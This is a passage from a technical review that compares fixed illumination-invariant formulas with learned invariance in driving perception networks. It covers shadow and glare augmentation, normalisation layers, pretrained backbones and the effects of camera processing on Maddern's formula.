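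The paper's own method improved lane detection by 4.23%, but that is an average over shadow, reflection, road damage and traffic, so it does not measure how much the method helps with shadow. The method starts from images on which the detector does worse than average and maps the areas that the detector attends to. Where the map doesn't match the true lanes, the method cuts out the area and blends it into other training images, which gives the detector more examples of whatever misled it.

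Software can also draw the shadow. *OVSegDT* darkens a random rectangle, apparently to between 0.4 and 0.8 of its original brightness. The rectangle keeps its colour and is much lighter than the example shadow, which leaves less than a third of the light in every channel. *ShadowCast* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places shadows more carefully in aerial and satellite images. It takes the outlines of buildings and trees from the segmentation labels, estimates the direction of the existing shadows from the brightness around those objects, and projects new ones in the same direction. The researchers report better segmentation, including when they combine the method with standard augmentation. The method suits views from above because most objects that cast shadows are in the picture, whereas a car's camera often records the shadow of a tree or lamp post but not the object itself.

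To imitate glare, the software has to add light that fades with distance from its source and then clip the result at 1.00. The closest example so far is Feldman and colleagues' retraining with artificial flashing lights, which dealt with emergency vehicles at night.

### Dividing each response by its surroundings

Divisive normalisation changes the network and needs no extra images. A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes many responses at every position. The added layer divides each response z by the activity around it:

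y = z / (β + Σ γ · |z′|)

The sum includes the responses z′ from all channels in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The network learns the weights γ and the constant β during training, whereas the formula for a colour-invariant layer comes from the physics of light.

If the weighted sum is 0.14 and β is 0.02, a response of 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.16, or 1.88. Halving the light halves both the response and the weighted sum, so the result is 0.15/0.09, or 1.67, a fall of only 11%. In deeper layers, the division acts on the outputs of filters. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels cancels an even veil, and the division can then restore some of the lost contrast. Dividing raw pixel values would not remove the veil.

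Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added four such layers to their segmentation network, which increased its number of parameters by 1.8%. They trained each version ten times. The table gives the average IoU after training on clear daytime images alone and after training on those images plus copies with simulated fog.

| Test images | Clear training, no added layers | Clear training, added layers | Clear and foggy training, no added layers | Clear and foggy training, added layers |
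|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Dense simulated fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Real night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The layers helped in every case, but the foggy images helped much more. They raised the night score by 0.10, twice as much as the layers did, although none of them are dark. Some of the gain may come from having four times as many training images. Once training included fog, the layers added only 0.01 or 0.02.

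The layers made the output much steadier under coloured light. Under the worst of the five colours, the overlap between predictions on the original and altered images rose from 0.37 to 0.75. None of the tests included cast shadows or glare, and fog is only a rough substitute for veiling glare.

### Relighting real scenes

To move a shadow realistically, software needs the shape of the scene and the position of the sun. *Shadow Transfer* (Carlson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2019) was an early attempt to do this for road scenes. Its network takes a depth map, a segmentation map and a sun position. The first stage predicts each pixel's brightness, and the second uses that brightness and the sun position to predict the pixel's colour.

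The recordings provide the training targets, because the time and place of each image determine where the sun was. The network learns to rebuild each image from its own maps and sun position. To relight a scene, the user enters a different position. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

loss = pixel difference + content difference + style difference + sun difference

The content and style terms compare features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The sun term compares features that respond to shadows and bright areas, taken from a network trained to estimate the sun's position.

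Carlson and colleagues rendered the same drives in CARLA under nine sun positions, so they could compare their results with the correct images. On 424 test images, structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 depending on the sun position. ComboGAN, a general network for converting images from one style to another, scored 0.60 to 0.78. They claim that their method scored higher at every sun position, but ComboGAN was ahead at one (0.780 against 0.770). Removing the sun term raised the scores slightly, but without it the lighting in real images from KITTI did not visibly change.

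These images could be poor training material for lane detection. The relighting network receives only maps derived from the original photograph. For KITTI, the segmentation map came from a network trained on Cityscapes, the German street images, whose classes don't include lane markings. Paint doesn't appear in a depth map either, so the relighting network has to generate the lines without input showing where they are. Carlson and colleagues also found blur in the results. They judged the KITTI images by eye and did not train a detector on them, so the study provides no evidence that relighting improves perception.

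*InvRGB+L* (2025) reconstructs a driving scene from camera and lidar recordings and renders it again at night, with streetlights and headlights. The original labels stay valid because the objects haven't moved. The researchers used 100 of these night images, containing 121 labelled cars, to fine-tune (continue training) an existing detector. The experiment was small and covered only night scenes.

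*Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) relights in the opposite direction, turning dark images into daylight ones before detection. In one experiment, the researchers trained the detector only on relit images. This adapts the detector to the relighting, but, as with glare removal, the relighting model may generate a plausible but made-up road where the dark image contained no usable detail. The researchers trained the relighting model on general photographs and used rendered driving scenes to test whether the benefit carries over to roads.

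### Pairs of images of one scene

With two images of a scene under different light, xᵃ and xᵇ, a team can penalise the network directly for treating them differently. This is called a consistency loss:

loss = L(f(xᵃ), y) + λ · D(f(xᵃ), f(xᵇ))

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets the weight of that difference in the loss. Suppose the network gives a patch of asphalt a 0.9 probability of being road in the sun and 0.5 in the shade. If D is the squared difference, it is 0.16. Training could reduce D by raising the second value or lowering the first, but lowering the first would increase the label term, because the patch is road. Without the label term, a network that gave the same answer to every image would have zero loss.

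Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2020), in *Illumination Normalization by Partially Impossible Encoder-Decoder Cost Function*, used image pairs in another way. An encoder g compresses an image into 16 numbers, and a decoder h builds an image from them. The network receives xᵃ but has to produce xᵇ, the same scene under other light:

loss = Σ r(h(g(xᵃ)), xᵇ)

Here r is 1 minus the structural similarity, and the sum runs over the scenes. The network can't predict every target exactly because the input doesn't indicate which lighting the target will have. Suppose a car seat has a brightness of 0.2 in half the targets and 0.8 in the other half. If r were the squared error, the best prediction would always be 0.5. The network therefore keeps the shape of the seat, which every target shares, and averages out the lighting.

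They tested the method on rendered car interiors. For each of three car models, the training set had 250 scenes under ten lighting conditions. The task was to decide whether each rear seat was empty or held an adult, a child seat or an infant seat. A plain encoder-decoder trained to reproduce its own input scored 73% to 80%, and the partly impossible target raised this to about 87%. With a triplet loss, which uses the class labels to place images of the same class close together in the 16-number code, accuracy reached 90% to 92% for the ordinary target and 92% to 94% for the partly impossible one. The triplet loss evidently accounted for much of the final accuracy.

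On roads, this objective could teach a network to erase cars and pedestrians. When Dias Da Cruz and colleagues applied it to outdoor webcams, the network removed most of the people and vehicles because they did not appear in every image of a place. Training on pairs of images from drives along a street at different hours would have the same effect, because the cars and pedestrians change as well as the light. A consistency loss that compares every pixel has the same weakness. A team would have to restrict the loss to fixed surfaces or use a simulator, where everything except the light can stay the same.

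### Unlabelled images from the new condition

Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained under one set of conditions so that it works under another. The unsupervised kind needs images from the new condition but no labels for them. One common method, self-training, uses the network's own confident predictions as labels:

loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(u), ŷ)

Here u is an unlabelled image and ŷ is the network's earlier prediction for it, usually restricted to pixels or objects above a confidence threshold. This works when most confident predictions are correct. If the network confidently labels a sunlit stripe as a lane marking, or a pedestrian hidden by glare as road, self-training reinforces the error.

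Smaller steps reduce this risk. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains models for successive times of day, from daylight through twilight to night, with each model starting from the previous one. It is less obvious what the steps would be for a shadow with a sharp edge.

Another method aligns features by training a second network to predict, from the first network's features, whether an image comes from the old lighting condition or the new one. The first network is trained to change its features until the second can no longer predict this. This removes information about lighting, but it can also remove differences that come from the content of the images. If the night images contain far fewer pedestrians than the daytime ones, making the two sets of features similar may require distorting the features for pedestrians.

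*RoCA* (2025) adapts an end-to-end driving model, which plans a path directly from camera images. In low light, the unadapted model's path was on average 0.577 metres from the recorded one, and its collision rate was 0.145%. Training on low-light images with correct answers reduced the distance to 0.547 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.228%. Adding RoCA's extra loss during the original training, with no adaptation, gave 0.564 metres and 0.129%. The paper reports that its unsupervised adaptation performs as well as the version trained with correct answers, or better. These distances differ by at most 3 centimetres, and the tests covered low light and motion blur, not shadow or glare.

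### Pretrained backbones and end-to-end driving

The backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features for the later stages. Instead of training one on road images, a team can use a large model, such as DINOv3, already trained on a huge and varied image collection. This type of training needs no labels. It typically rewards similar features for differently cropped and coloured copies of a picture, so it applies a consistency loss on a very large scale.

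In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest reduction in appearance-related losses among recent driving studies. They replaced the backbones of three end-to-end planners with DINOv3 and froze it, so training changed only the later stages. For testing, they used an image generator to change the appearance of 2,304 real driving scenes while keeping the layout nearly the same. The ten styles include rain, snow, sunrise, sunset, digital noise and dappled light. A comparison version kept its original backbone but was also trained on five of the styles. They then tested all versions on the other five.

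The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort. The table shows how it changes from the original images to the restyled ones.

| Planner | Original backbone | Original backbone, five styles in training | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
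| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

With DINOv3, no planner lost even one point. Freezing the backbone was essential. When Wang and colleagues used a smaller version of DINOv3 in LTF, the score fell from 86.4 to 84.5 with the backbone frozen and from 86.4 to 79.9 when they trained it along with the planner. The trained backbone scored slightly higher on a large set of ordinary scenes (86.8 against 86.4), so the usual check on ordinary images would have ranked the less robust model higher.

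DINOv3's size may explain part of its advantage. It is much larger than the ResNet-34 backbone it replaced in two of the planners, and the smaller version lost about twice as much as the larger one. The planners also did not drive in a closed loop. On a separate, harder benchmark, the planners trained on extra styles did about as well as the DINOv3 versions in two of three cases.

The study doesn't show how well DINOv3 works in shadow or glare. The results are averages over the five test styles, so there is no separate score for dappled light, and none of the styles adds lens glare or saturation.

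*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) also found an advantage for pretrained features when it changed up to three factors at once, such as time of day, season and weather. A driving policy with DINO features had accuracies of 86%, 82% and 85% with one, two and three changes, while a similar policy without pretrained features had 63%, 56% and 49%. Time of day was one of the most damaging factors, but that category includes every other effect of the hour as well as darkness.

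Pretraining doesn't always help on driving images. In *U-SEG* (2026), the earlier DINOv2 did worse than a basic ResNet-50 at segmenting Cityscapes, even after the researchers tried longer training and freezing most of the model. The paper attributes this to the lack of variety in the driving data, noting that DINOv2 did better on a more varied collection. The result shows that a large backbone can lower accuracy in ordinary conditions, though the experiment didn't test lighting.

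Of the recent studies covered here, LanEvil++ has the clearest separate scores for shadow and reflection. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tests two end-to-end planners in reconstructed scenes. Its difficulty levels change the traffic along with the light, and the hardest one combines night and blinding glare, so a low score there could have several causes.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests sunlight glare as a separate condition on a real vehicle. It compares a driving model before and after fine-tuning, with three runs of a full route for each condition. The field needs tests like this, but three runs are very few. Even if all three runs were independent and succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

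### How training fails

Rare conditions have little influence on training. Suppose 100 images out of 100,000 show a low sun ahead, and the loss on each is ten times the usual. They contribute only 1% of the total loss, so training mostly improves performance on the other images. Showing the low-sun images 50 times as often raises their contribution to 33%. But there are still only 100 of them, and if most come from one road, the network may memorise the road or use the lighting to predict what is in the scene.

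Simulated images can provide the missing variety, but their light and surfaces differ from real ones, so adding a few real images helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a lane detector on simulated roads, then fine-tuned it on 100 images from each of three real collections. This closed 51% to 75% of the F1 gap with a detector trained on the full real collection.

Fine-tuning detectors trained on real roads with LanEvil++'s simulated training images raised their F1 on its test set by 9 to 15 points. Those training images contain no shadow or reflection disturbances, so the detectors probably adapted to the look of the simulator rather than becoming more resistant to shadow and reflection.

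The same fine-tuning lowered F1 on the real test sets by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' study, however, adding foggy images raised the clear-day score from 0.75 to 0.78, so such a loss is not inevitable. Even a small loss matters because ordinary light is so common. If a method gains 10 points in glare and loses 1 point elsewhere, the average score falls unless glare appears in more than about 9% of the images. A team might still accept that trade if the method helps the network detect pedestrians it would otherwise miss in glare.

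## Choosing between a fixed formula and learned invariance

To compare the two approaches fairly, a team would train the same network on ordinary colour images and on normalised ones, then test both in lighting that the training images didn't include. The team should randomly vary the brightness of the colour images during training, because most teams would do that anyway. It should also train each version several times, since chance alone can move a score by a few points. None of the studies below does all of this, and most tested in darkness.

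### What a network loses without colour

*On the Impact of Illumination-Invariant Image Pre-transformation* (Alshammari, Akcay and Breckon, 2018) compares colour with illumination-invariant images on ordinary street scenes. It uses SegNet, a segmentation network, and CamVid, a dataset of 367 training and 233 test images labelled with eleven classes. It tests four formulas that each turn a colour image into a grey one. One is by Maddern and colleagues, and the other three, named after Finlayson, Krajník and Álvarez, project colour ratios onto one axis.

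They then repeated the training with hue and colour saturation added to each invariant image as two more channels. Hue is a colour's position on the colour circle. Colour saturation is a colour's distance from grey and is unrelated to saturated pixels. Each class column in the table gives the share of that class's pixels that the network labelled correctly.

| Input | mIoU | Road | Pavement | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
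|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Maddern's formula | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Maddern's formula with hue and saturation | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Krajník's formula | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Krajník's formula with hue and saturation | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Álvarez's formula | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
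| Álvarez's formula with hue and saturation | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

All the invariant images scored below colour when used alone. Maddern's formula gives every grey the same value, so a grey pavement looks much like a grey road. Road accuracy rose, but pavement accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.53, probably because the network labelled much of the pavement as road. Adding hue and saturation brought pavement accuracy back to 0.89, but the network still mistook 8% of the pavement for road, compared with 4% for ordinary colour. A vehicle that makes this mistake may treat the pavement as drivable.

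The paper's table lists an mIoU of 0.58 for Finlayson's formula with hue and saturation, the highest of all, but this figure can't be right. The average precision is also 0.58, and a class's IoU can equal its precision only if the network misses none of that class's pixels. That would require a recall of 1, but the table gives 0.60. The best result given in the text is 56%. Álvarez's formula stayed below ordinary colour even with hue and saturation, so the gain is clear for only two of the four formulas.

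The colour network may also have been trained differently from the others. Alshammari and colleagues list colour images among the inputs used to train SegNet, but their results table labels the colour scores as the reference results of the original SegNet work. They include a full table of the colour network's mistakes, which suggests that they at least ran it themselves. If they didn't retrain it, part of the rise from 0.46 to 0.56 could come from different training.

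The comparison also lacks a version with ordinary brightness, hue and saturation, so we can't tell whether the invariant image helped or SegNet learned better because colour was given as hue and saturation.

However, the invariant images had some disadvantages in this test. SegNet's first half was pretrained on ordinary images, the formula used an α value from another camera, and Upcroft and colleagues had found CamVid's compressed images too noisy to convert.

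Alshammari's thesis, *On Semantic Segmentation for Vehicle Sensing in Adverse Conditions* (2022), describes the method as a way to reduce lighting differences in scenes with shadows. But the CamVid scores cover all the test images together, and the study has no separate shadow test.

Adding hue and saturation also brings the shadow back into the input. In the earlier example, the grey road's saturation, calculated from linear values, rises from 0 in the sun to 0.66 in the bluish shadow. The hue of the grass moves from 108 to 153 degrees, from green towards blue-green. The invariant channel hardly changes at the shadow's edge, but the other two change a lot, and the network can learn to ignore them there only from suitable training images.

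### Training by day and testing by night

The case for a fixed formula is stronger when the test light is unlike anything in the training images. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel and colleagues (2021) put such a formula into the first layer of a network. A physics prior is knowledge of how light and surfaces form an image, built into the network instead of learned from examples.

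Their layer turns red, green and blue into a brightness signal E and two colour-contrast signals. It measures how steeply each signal changes across the image and divides by the brightness:

edge strength = √(sum of the squared slopes of the three signals) / E

If the light halves, the slopes and E both halve, so the edge strength stays the same. The layer then takes the logarithm and rescales the result, and the rest of the network receives this edge map in place of the colours. Training adjusts only one number in the layer, the scale, which sets how widely the layer blurs the image before measuring the slopes. A larger scale suppresses more noise but loses fine detail.

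Lengyel and colleagues trained only on daytime images. Adding the layer raised accuracy in classifying objects at night from 48.3% to 59.7%, and raised mIoU on Dark Zurich, a collection of night street scenes, from 30.6 to 34.5. Adaptation with night images reached 42.5, so the layer achieved about a third of that improvement.

These gains don't extend to invariant images in general, because most of the fixed colour formulas in the paper's comparison scored below ordinary colour. Unlike the formulas tested on CamVid, an edge map keeps the boundary between white paint and grey asphalt.

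Adding the invariant channel to the colour image made the results worse. This seems to contradict the CamVid study, in which adding colour to the invariant image helped. The difference is probably due to the test light. Colour is a useful clue when the test light resembles the training light, but it misleads a network that trains by day and works at night. The extra channel offers little protection because daytime training doesn't push the network to use it when colour already gives the right answer.

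A team that wants to use both kinds of image therefore needs to do more than add a channel. It could run them separately, as McManus and colleagues did when they used the invariant image only after the grey one failed to give a position. It could also blank out the colour channels at random during training, so that the network also has to work without them. That might help, but Lengyel and colleagues' result doesn't show whether it does.

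Training can also use the physics without changing the input. In *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, Du, Shi and Deng (2024) used the Retinex idea of splitting an image into illumination and reflectance, and trained their detector to learn features of the reflectance. Their method splits images twice in succession and penalises disagreement between the two results. In the paper's supplementary material, the full method raises a detector's mAP from 15.2 to 23.5. Other settings for the part that predicts reflectance gave between 18.6 and 22.4, so even the worst setting improved on the original detector, but by less than half as much as the full method.

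*Similarity Min-Max* (2023) learns invariance without a physical formula for reflectance. It darkens daytime images so that the network's features differ as much as possible from those of the originals, then trains the network to make the features similar again. Neither this method nor the colour-invariant layer needs night images, so a lack of night data is not by itself a reason to choose a fixed formula.

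### Stronger networks gain less

In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed formula on five networks, so their results can show how much the benefit depends on the network. The formula blurs the image five times in succession and subtracts the average of the five blurred copies from the original. It is close to the difference of Gaussians described earlier and needs no information about the camera.

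They trained each network on daytime images from Cityscapes, once with ordinary colour and once with each of three versions of the contrast image, and repeated every training run three times. The tests included ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. The table gives the mIoU for ordinary colour and then for the version that calculates contrast separately in red, green and blue.

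| Network | Fog | Rain | Snow | All conditions, including night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 39.2 → 50.7 | 33.3 → 38.6 | 24.2 → 32.6 | 23.6 → 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 45.4 → 45.7 | 35.4 → 33.4 | 26.9 → 27.8 | 25.7 → 28.2 |
| SegFormer | 63.7 → 54.6 | 45.5 → 42.2 | 46.9 → 41.9 | 41.1 → 38.7 |
| Mask2Former with ResNet-50 | 64.7 → 63.8 | 49.9 → 44.9 | 48.2 → 47.0 | 42.1 → 45.2 |
| Mask2Former with InternImage | 84.1 → 81.4 | 74.2 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 70.7 | 72.0 → 68.4 |

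The weaker networks improved a lot at night. On Dark Zurich, DeepLabv3+ rose from 7.6 to 18.5 and Mask2Former with ResNet-50 rose from 18.2 to 24.9, but a score of 18.5 is still far too low for driving. Lengyel and colleagues' plain colour network scored 30.6 on Dark Zurich, although the two studies may have used different images from it.

The last two rows of the table use the same later stages and differ mainly in the backbone. The formula raised the overall score by 3 points with the small ResNet-50 but lowered it by nearly 4 with the much larger InternImage. Perhaps the larger backbone already handles most changes of light, so the formula mainly removes information it could have used. Changing from DeepLabv3+ to InternImage raised the overall score by 48 points, while adding the formula to DeepLabv3+ raised it by 11.

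The paper's summary of these results is too favourable. The paper says the contrast images help across the networks in fog and snow, but in fog only DeepLabv3+ and UPerNet gained with any version. It also says daytime accuracy hardly changes, yet Mask2Former with ResNet-50 fell from 77.4 to 74.0 on Cityscapes. InternImage's overall score fell more than its score in fog, rain or snow, which suggests it also did worse at night, although the paper reports night-time gains for every version.

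Stracke and colleagues left out strong augmentation to measure the formula by itself, so their study doesn't show whether the formula would still help a network trained on many kinds of light. They also compared it with AllWeather-Net, a learned method that enhances dark and bad-weather images. With Mask2Former, the fixed contrast images did better than AllWeather-Net, and in several cases combining the two did better still. This is one of the few direct wins for a fixed formula over a learned method, although AllWeather-Net enhances images rather than making the network itself more robust.

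Scores also vary by chance across the three training runs. The plain DeepLabv3+ score in fog has a reported spread of 4.4 points either way, so a gain of about one point from a single run is weak evidence.

### Letting a network set the formula

A formula with fixed settings has to work in both bright and dark parts of an image. Rad, Roth and Lepetit (2020), in *ALCN*, found that these parts need different settings. When they optimised a difference of Gaussians separately for bright and dark images, the dark images needed wider filters, and the settings for each group did worse on the other. A wider filter averages more pixels, which probably helps with noise.

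Rad, Roth and Lepetit's method applies ten fixed blurring filters, from very narrow to fairly wide, and takes a weighted sum of the filtered images. A small network predicts the weights for each pixel from its surroundings. Because the right weights are unknown, they trained this network together with an object detector and adjusted both according to the detector's errors. For training, they expanded a small set of photographs of objects under different lamps by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and background, sometimes clipping bright pixels to imitate saturation.

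They then froze the weight-predicting network and used it on new objects. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1. A detector using the method, with training that started from one real photograph of each object, scored 0.787, compared with 0.606 for the best plain network they could find. Standard networks with 20 to 110 layers scored 0.456 to 0.589. The test objects included a shiny metal watch, on which two common forms of local contrast normalisation scored below 0.1.

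The difference was larger when a network had to find the position and orientation of a toy duck. In unchanged light, the network was right in every frame with or without the method. In the last four test sequences, where the light was very different, the method raised the share of correct frames from 0% to between 50% and 76%.

The gains are large, but Rad and colleagues designed the tests for cases with very few training images. A driving team usually has thousands of labelled images and can train the network itself on varied light. The results support adaptive normalisation for a new task with very little data, but the method would still need a separate test on road scenes.

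The method is also harder to check than a fixed formula. Because its weights depend on the image and may change from frame to frame, a calculation for one shadow or one instance of glare does not apply everywhere.

### Time per image

Maddern's formula takes little computation. Software can store the logarithms of all 256 possible values in a table, so each pixel needs three look-ups, two multiplications and two subtractions. A 1280 × 720 camera at 30 frames per second produces about 28 million pixels a second, so the formula takes roughly 190 million steps a second, which a modern processor can easily manage.

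More elaborate formulas take much longer. The shadow-erosion method SENA needs 25 milliseconds for a 640 × 480 image. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a 1280 × 720 image would take about 75 milliseconds, more than twice the 33 milliseconds available per frame. Sabry and colleagues wrote SENA in Python, and a faster implementation could close some of that gap.

Rad and colleagues' method took 50 milliseconds to process an image of only 128 × 128 pixels on a desktop graphics card. At the same rate, a 1280 × 720 image would take 2.8 seconds, about 85 times too slow to keep up with the camera. A current graphics card would reduce that gap.

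Learned invariance adds no running time if the team changes only the training images or objective, because the finished network is the same size, but switching to a larger backbone does add time. None of these papers compares the running time of a fixed formula and a learned alternative on the same vehicle computer, so a team has to measure the difference itself.

Stracke and colleagues suggest moving the contrast formula into the sensor, since it needs only simple averages and subtractions. Most contrast values are close to zero, and the sensor wouldn't have to transmit them. The researchers estimate that this could save about a third of the power the sensor uses to send data. They report that the networks tolerate setting 60% to 70% of the values to zero, but this is not true of every version. With 60% of the values removed, DeepLabv3+'s score on daytime streets fell from 66.5 to 60.6 with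 grey contrast images, but only from 66.6 to 64.6 with a version that separates brightness from colour differences.

### How far night results apply to shadow and glare

Darkness, shadow and glare change an edge in different ways, so a method that works well at night may not work as well in shadow or glare. The table shows the results of applying the central step of the colour-invariant layer to brightness alone. This step divides the difference across an edge by the average of its two sides. The asphalt and marking values are from the earlier examples.

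| Edge | Brightness on the two sides | Difference divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking in ordinary light | 0.30 and 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Marking in half the light | 0.15 and 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Marking under a veil of 0.40 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shadow on plain asphalt | 0.10 and 0.016 | 1.45 |

Dimmer light doesn't change the marking's edge strength in the layer's output, which fits the gains at night, but a veil of glare reduces it by two thirds. The shadow's edge remains stronger than the marking's, as with the Laplacian of the logarithm, so the layer could do well on Dark Zurich and still mistake a railing's shadow for lane markings.

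The contrast images have similar problems. In a finished picture, after the tone curve, the difference is 0.23 between the marking and the asphalt and 0.20 across the shadow edge. Subtracting a blurred copy leaves both edges at almost the same strength. The veil reduces the marking's difference to 0.12, a smaller loss than in the table. Subtraction has some advantage over division in glare, but none of these studies measured it.

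Some night images show glare from headlights and streetlights, but the published scores don't separate these images from ones that are merely dark. A streetlight at night is also a poor substitute for a low sun that fills the windscreen with stray light.

The same caution applies to learned invariance, because darkening whole training images doesn't create shadow edges. In separate tests on shadow, fixed colour formulas helped vehicles find their position as shadows changed, while the standard training methods in LanEvil++ recovered only about 1% of lane accuracy. These results don't show which approach is better at finding markings or pedestrians in shadow, because the tests measured different tasks.

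### Making the choice

For a network that has to recognise many kinds of objects, it is safer to start with colour images, a strong pretrained backbone and training images taken in varied light. The largest differences in these studies came from the network and its data, and the formulas that remove colour did worst on tasks with many classes. Wang and colleagues' results with frozen DINOv3 backbones also support this approach, although they did not score shadow or glare separately.

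A fixed formula makes sense for narrower tasks. Maddern's formula suits position finding in daylight shadow, where white markings matter less and a separate grey image can be used at night. A contrast formula is worth trying on a small network running on a weak processor, or on a task with very few labelled images. A fixed formula helps little against strong glare, so a team should rely on better image capture and on training images that contain glare.

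The best argument for a formula that works on one pixel at a time is that it can be checked completely. An 8-bit colour pixel has about 16.8 million possible values, and a computer can check the formula's output for every one of them. No one can do this for a learned network, whose input is a whole image. The check covers only the formula, so the network that receives its output still needs the same tests in shadow, glare and darkness as any other network.

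Before adopting a formula, a team should train its own network at least three times with it and three times without, using the same augmentation, and compare the results on paired images for each condition. The team should keep the formula only if it improves the results by more than they vary between runs and doesn't lower the score for pedestrians or pavement.

| Question | Points towards a fixed formula | Points towards learned invariance |
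|---|---|---|
| What training data is available? | few labelled images, with little variety of light | many images, including shadow and glare or good imitations of them |
| How well does the team know the camera? | linear images and a known colour response (a contrast formula needs neither) | compressed pictures from an unknown camera |
| Does the task need colour? | no, as in position finding | yes, as with traffic lights, signs and telling pavement from road |
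| What can the vehicle's computer run? | a small network and a few simple steps per pixel | a large pretrained backbone, or the existing network after better training |
| What does the team have to verify? | the exact output of the normalisation step | the accuracy of the whole system, with enough test drives in each kind of light |

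## Moving the system to another camera

A formula and a network may pass every test, but the tests use only one camera. If the manufacturer later fits a different sensor or lens, or updates the camera's processing software, the same road in the same light produces different pixel values. Engineers can calculate much of the effect on a fixed formula in advance, but they have to measure the effect on a trained network.

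### Using the wrong α

Maddern and colleagues took the peak wavelengths of three Point Grey cameras from the data sheets of their sensors and calculated α for each.

| Camera | Blue peak | Green peak | Red peak | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper2 | 470 nm | 540 nm | 620 nm | 0.464 |
| Bumblebee2 | 460 nm | 540 nm | 610 nm | 0.398 |
| Flea2 | 470 nm | 535 nm | 610 nm | 0.471 |

The Bumblebee2 and the Flea2 differ by only 10 nanometres in blue and 5 nanometres in green, but this changes α from 0.398 to 0.471.

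Suppose a team moves its software from the Bumblebee2 to the Grasshopper2 and forgets to change α. The colour of daylight then no longer cancels completely, and when the colour temperature rises, the invariant value I shifts by

shift in I = 14,388,000 × (1/λ2 − α/λ1 − (1 − α)/λ3) × fall in 1/T

The number 14,388,000 is the constant c from the derivation of the formula, in nanometre-kelvins. With α = 0.398 and the Grasshopper2's wavelengths, the bracket is 0.001852 − 0.000847 − 0.000971, or 0.000034. If the light goes from 5,000 K to 10,000 K, 1/T falls by 0.0001 and I rises by about 0.05. The uncorrected ratio log(G/R) would shift by 0.34, so the formula still removes about 86% of the change.

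The shift is 0.10 over the full range of daylight, from 4,000 K to 25,000 K. That is small compared with the gap of 0.83 between road and grass in the earlier example, but it could hide the difference between two similar paving materials.

For any light, the shift equals the error in α multiplied by the change in log(B/R). Here that is 0.066 × 0.74, or about 0.05. Maddern's group found an α of 0.49 by searching real images. If that value is right for the Grasshopper2, using the data sheet's 0.464 leaves a shift of about 0.02. A green peak at 536 nanometres instead of 540 would account for the whole difference between the two values. A peak is easy to misread by 4 nanometres when the filter passes a band tens of nanometres wide.

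The correct α removes the effect of daylight, but the same brick wall can still have one stable value on the old camera and another on the new one. The two cameras' channel sensitivities add different constants to I, and their filters sample the wall's reflectance at different wavelengths. A team that stores invariant values in a map, as Maddern's group did for localisation, may therefore have to record the map again.

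### How the image signal processor changes the result

The formula expects a linear image, but many cameras output only processed images. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) describes the usual processing order, in which white balance is followed by non-linear steps such as hue and saturation changes and global and local tone mapping. Some of these steps do much more damage than others.

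| Processing step | Effect on I | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve | multiplies I by the exponent | yes |
| Fixed white balance | adds the same constant everywhere | yes |
| Automatic white balance | adds an offset that can change with every frame | if the camera records its gains |
| Colour conversion matrix | mixes the channels before the logarithm | if the matrix is known and nothing has clipped |
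| Local tone mapping | scales I differently across the picture | rarely |
| Clipping | replaces the true value with a wrong one | no |

Raising every pixel value to the power 1/2.2 multiplies its logarithm by 0.45. This shrinks the gap between road and grass from 0.83 to 0.38, but daylight still cancels with the same α. Fixed white balance multiplies each channel by a gain. Gains of 2.0 for red, 1.0 for green and 1.5 for blue lower I by 0.56 for every pixel in every frame, so the differences between surfaces stay the same.

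Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light in each frame. If it followed daylight perfectly, its gains would change along the same line as daylight, and the formula would cancel them too. Errors arise when it attributes the scene's colour to the light. The simple grey-world method, for example, assumes that the average colour of every picture is grey. It changes nothing when grey road fills the frame, but if grass then fills half the frame, the average becomes 0.05 in red, 0.07 in green and 0.045 in blue, and the method multiplies red by 1.40 and blue by 1.56. The road's I drops from 0 to −0.39, about eight times the shift from the wrong α, although neither the light nor the road has changed.

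The offset doesn't affect a program that compares pixels within one frame, because it is the same for every pixel. But a network that has learned to associate road with I = 0 may well fail.

Local tone mapping can make the shadow reappear in I. Suppose the processor uses an exponent of 0.45 in the sunlit part of a picture and a lower exponent of 0.35 in the shaded part to brighten it. The I of grass, which was 0.83 in the sun and 0.78 in the shade, becomes 0.37 and 0.27. No choice of α can correct this, because the exponent depends on the position in the picture.

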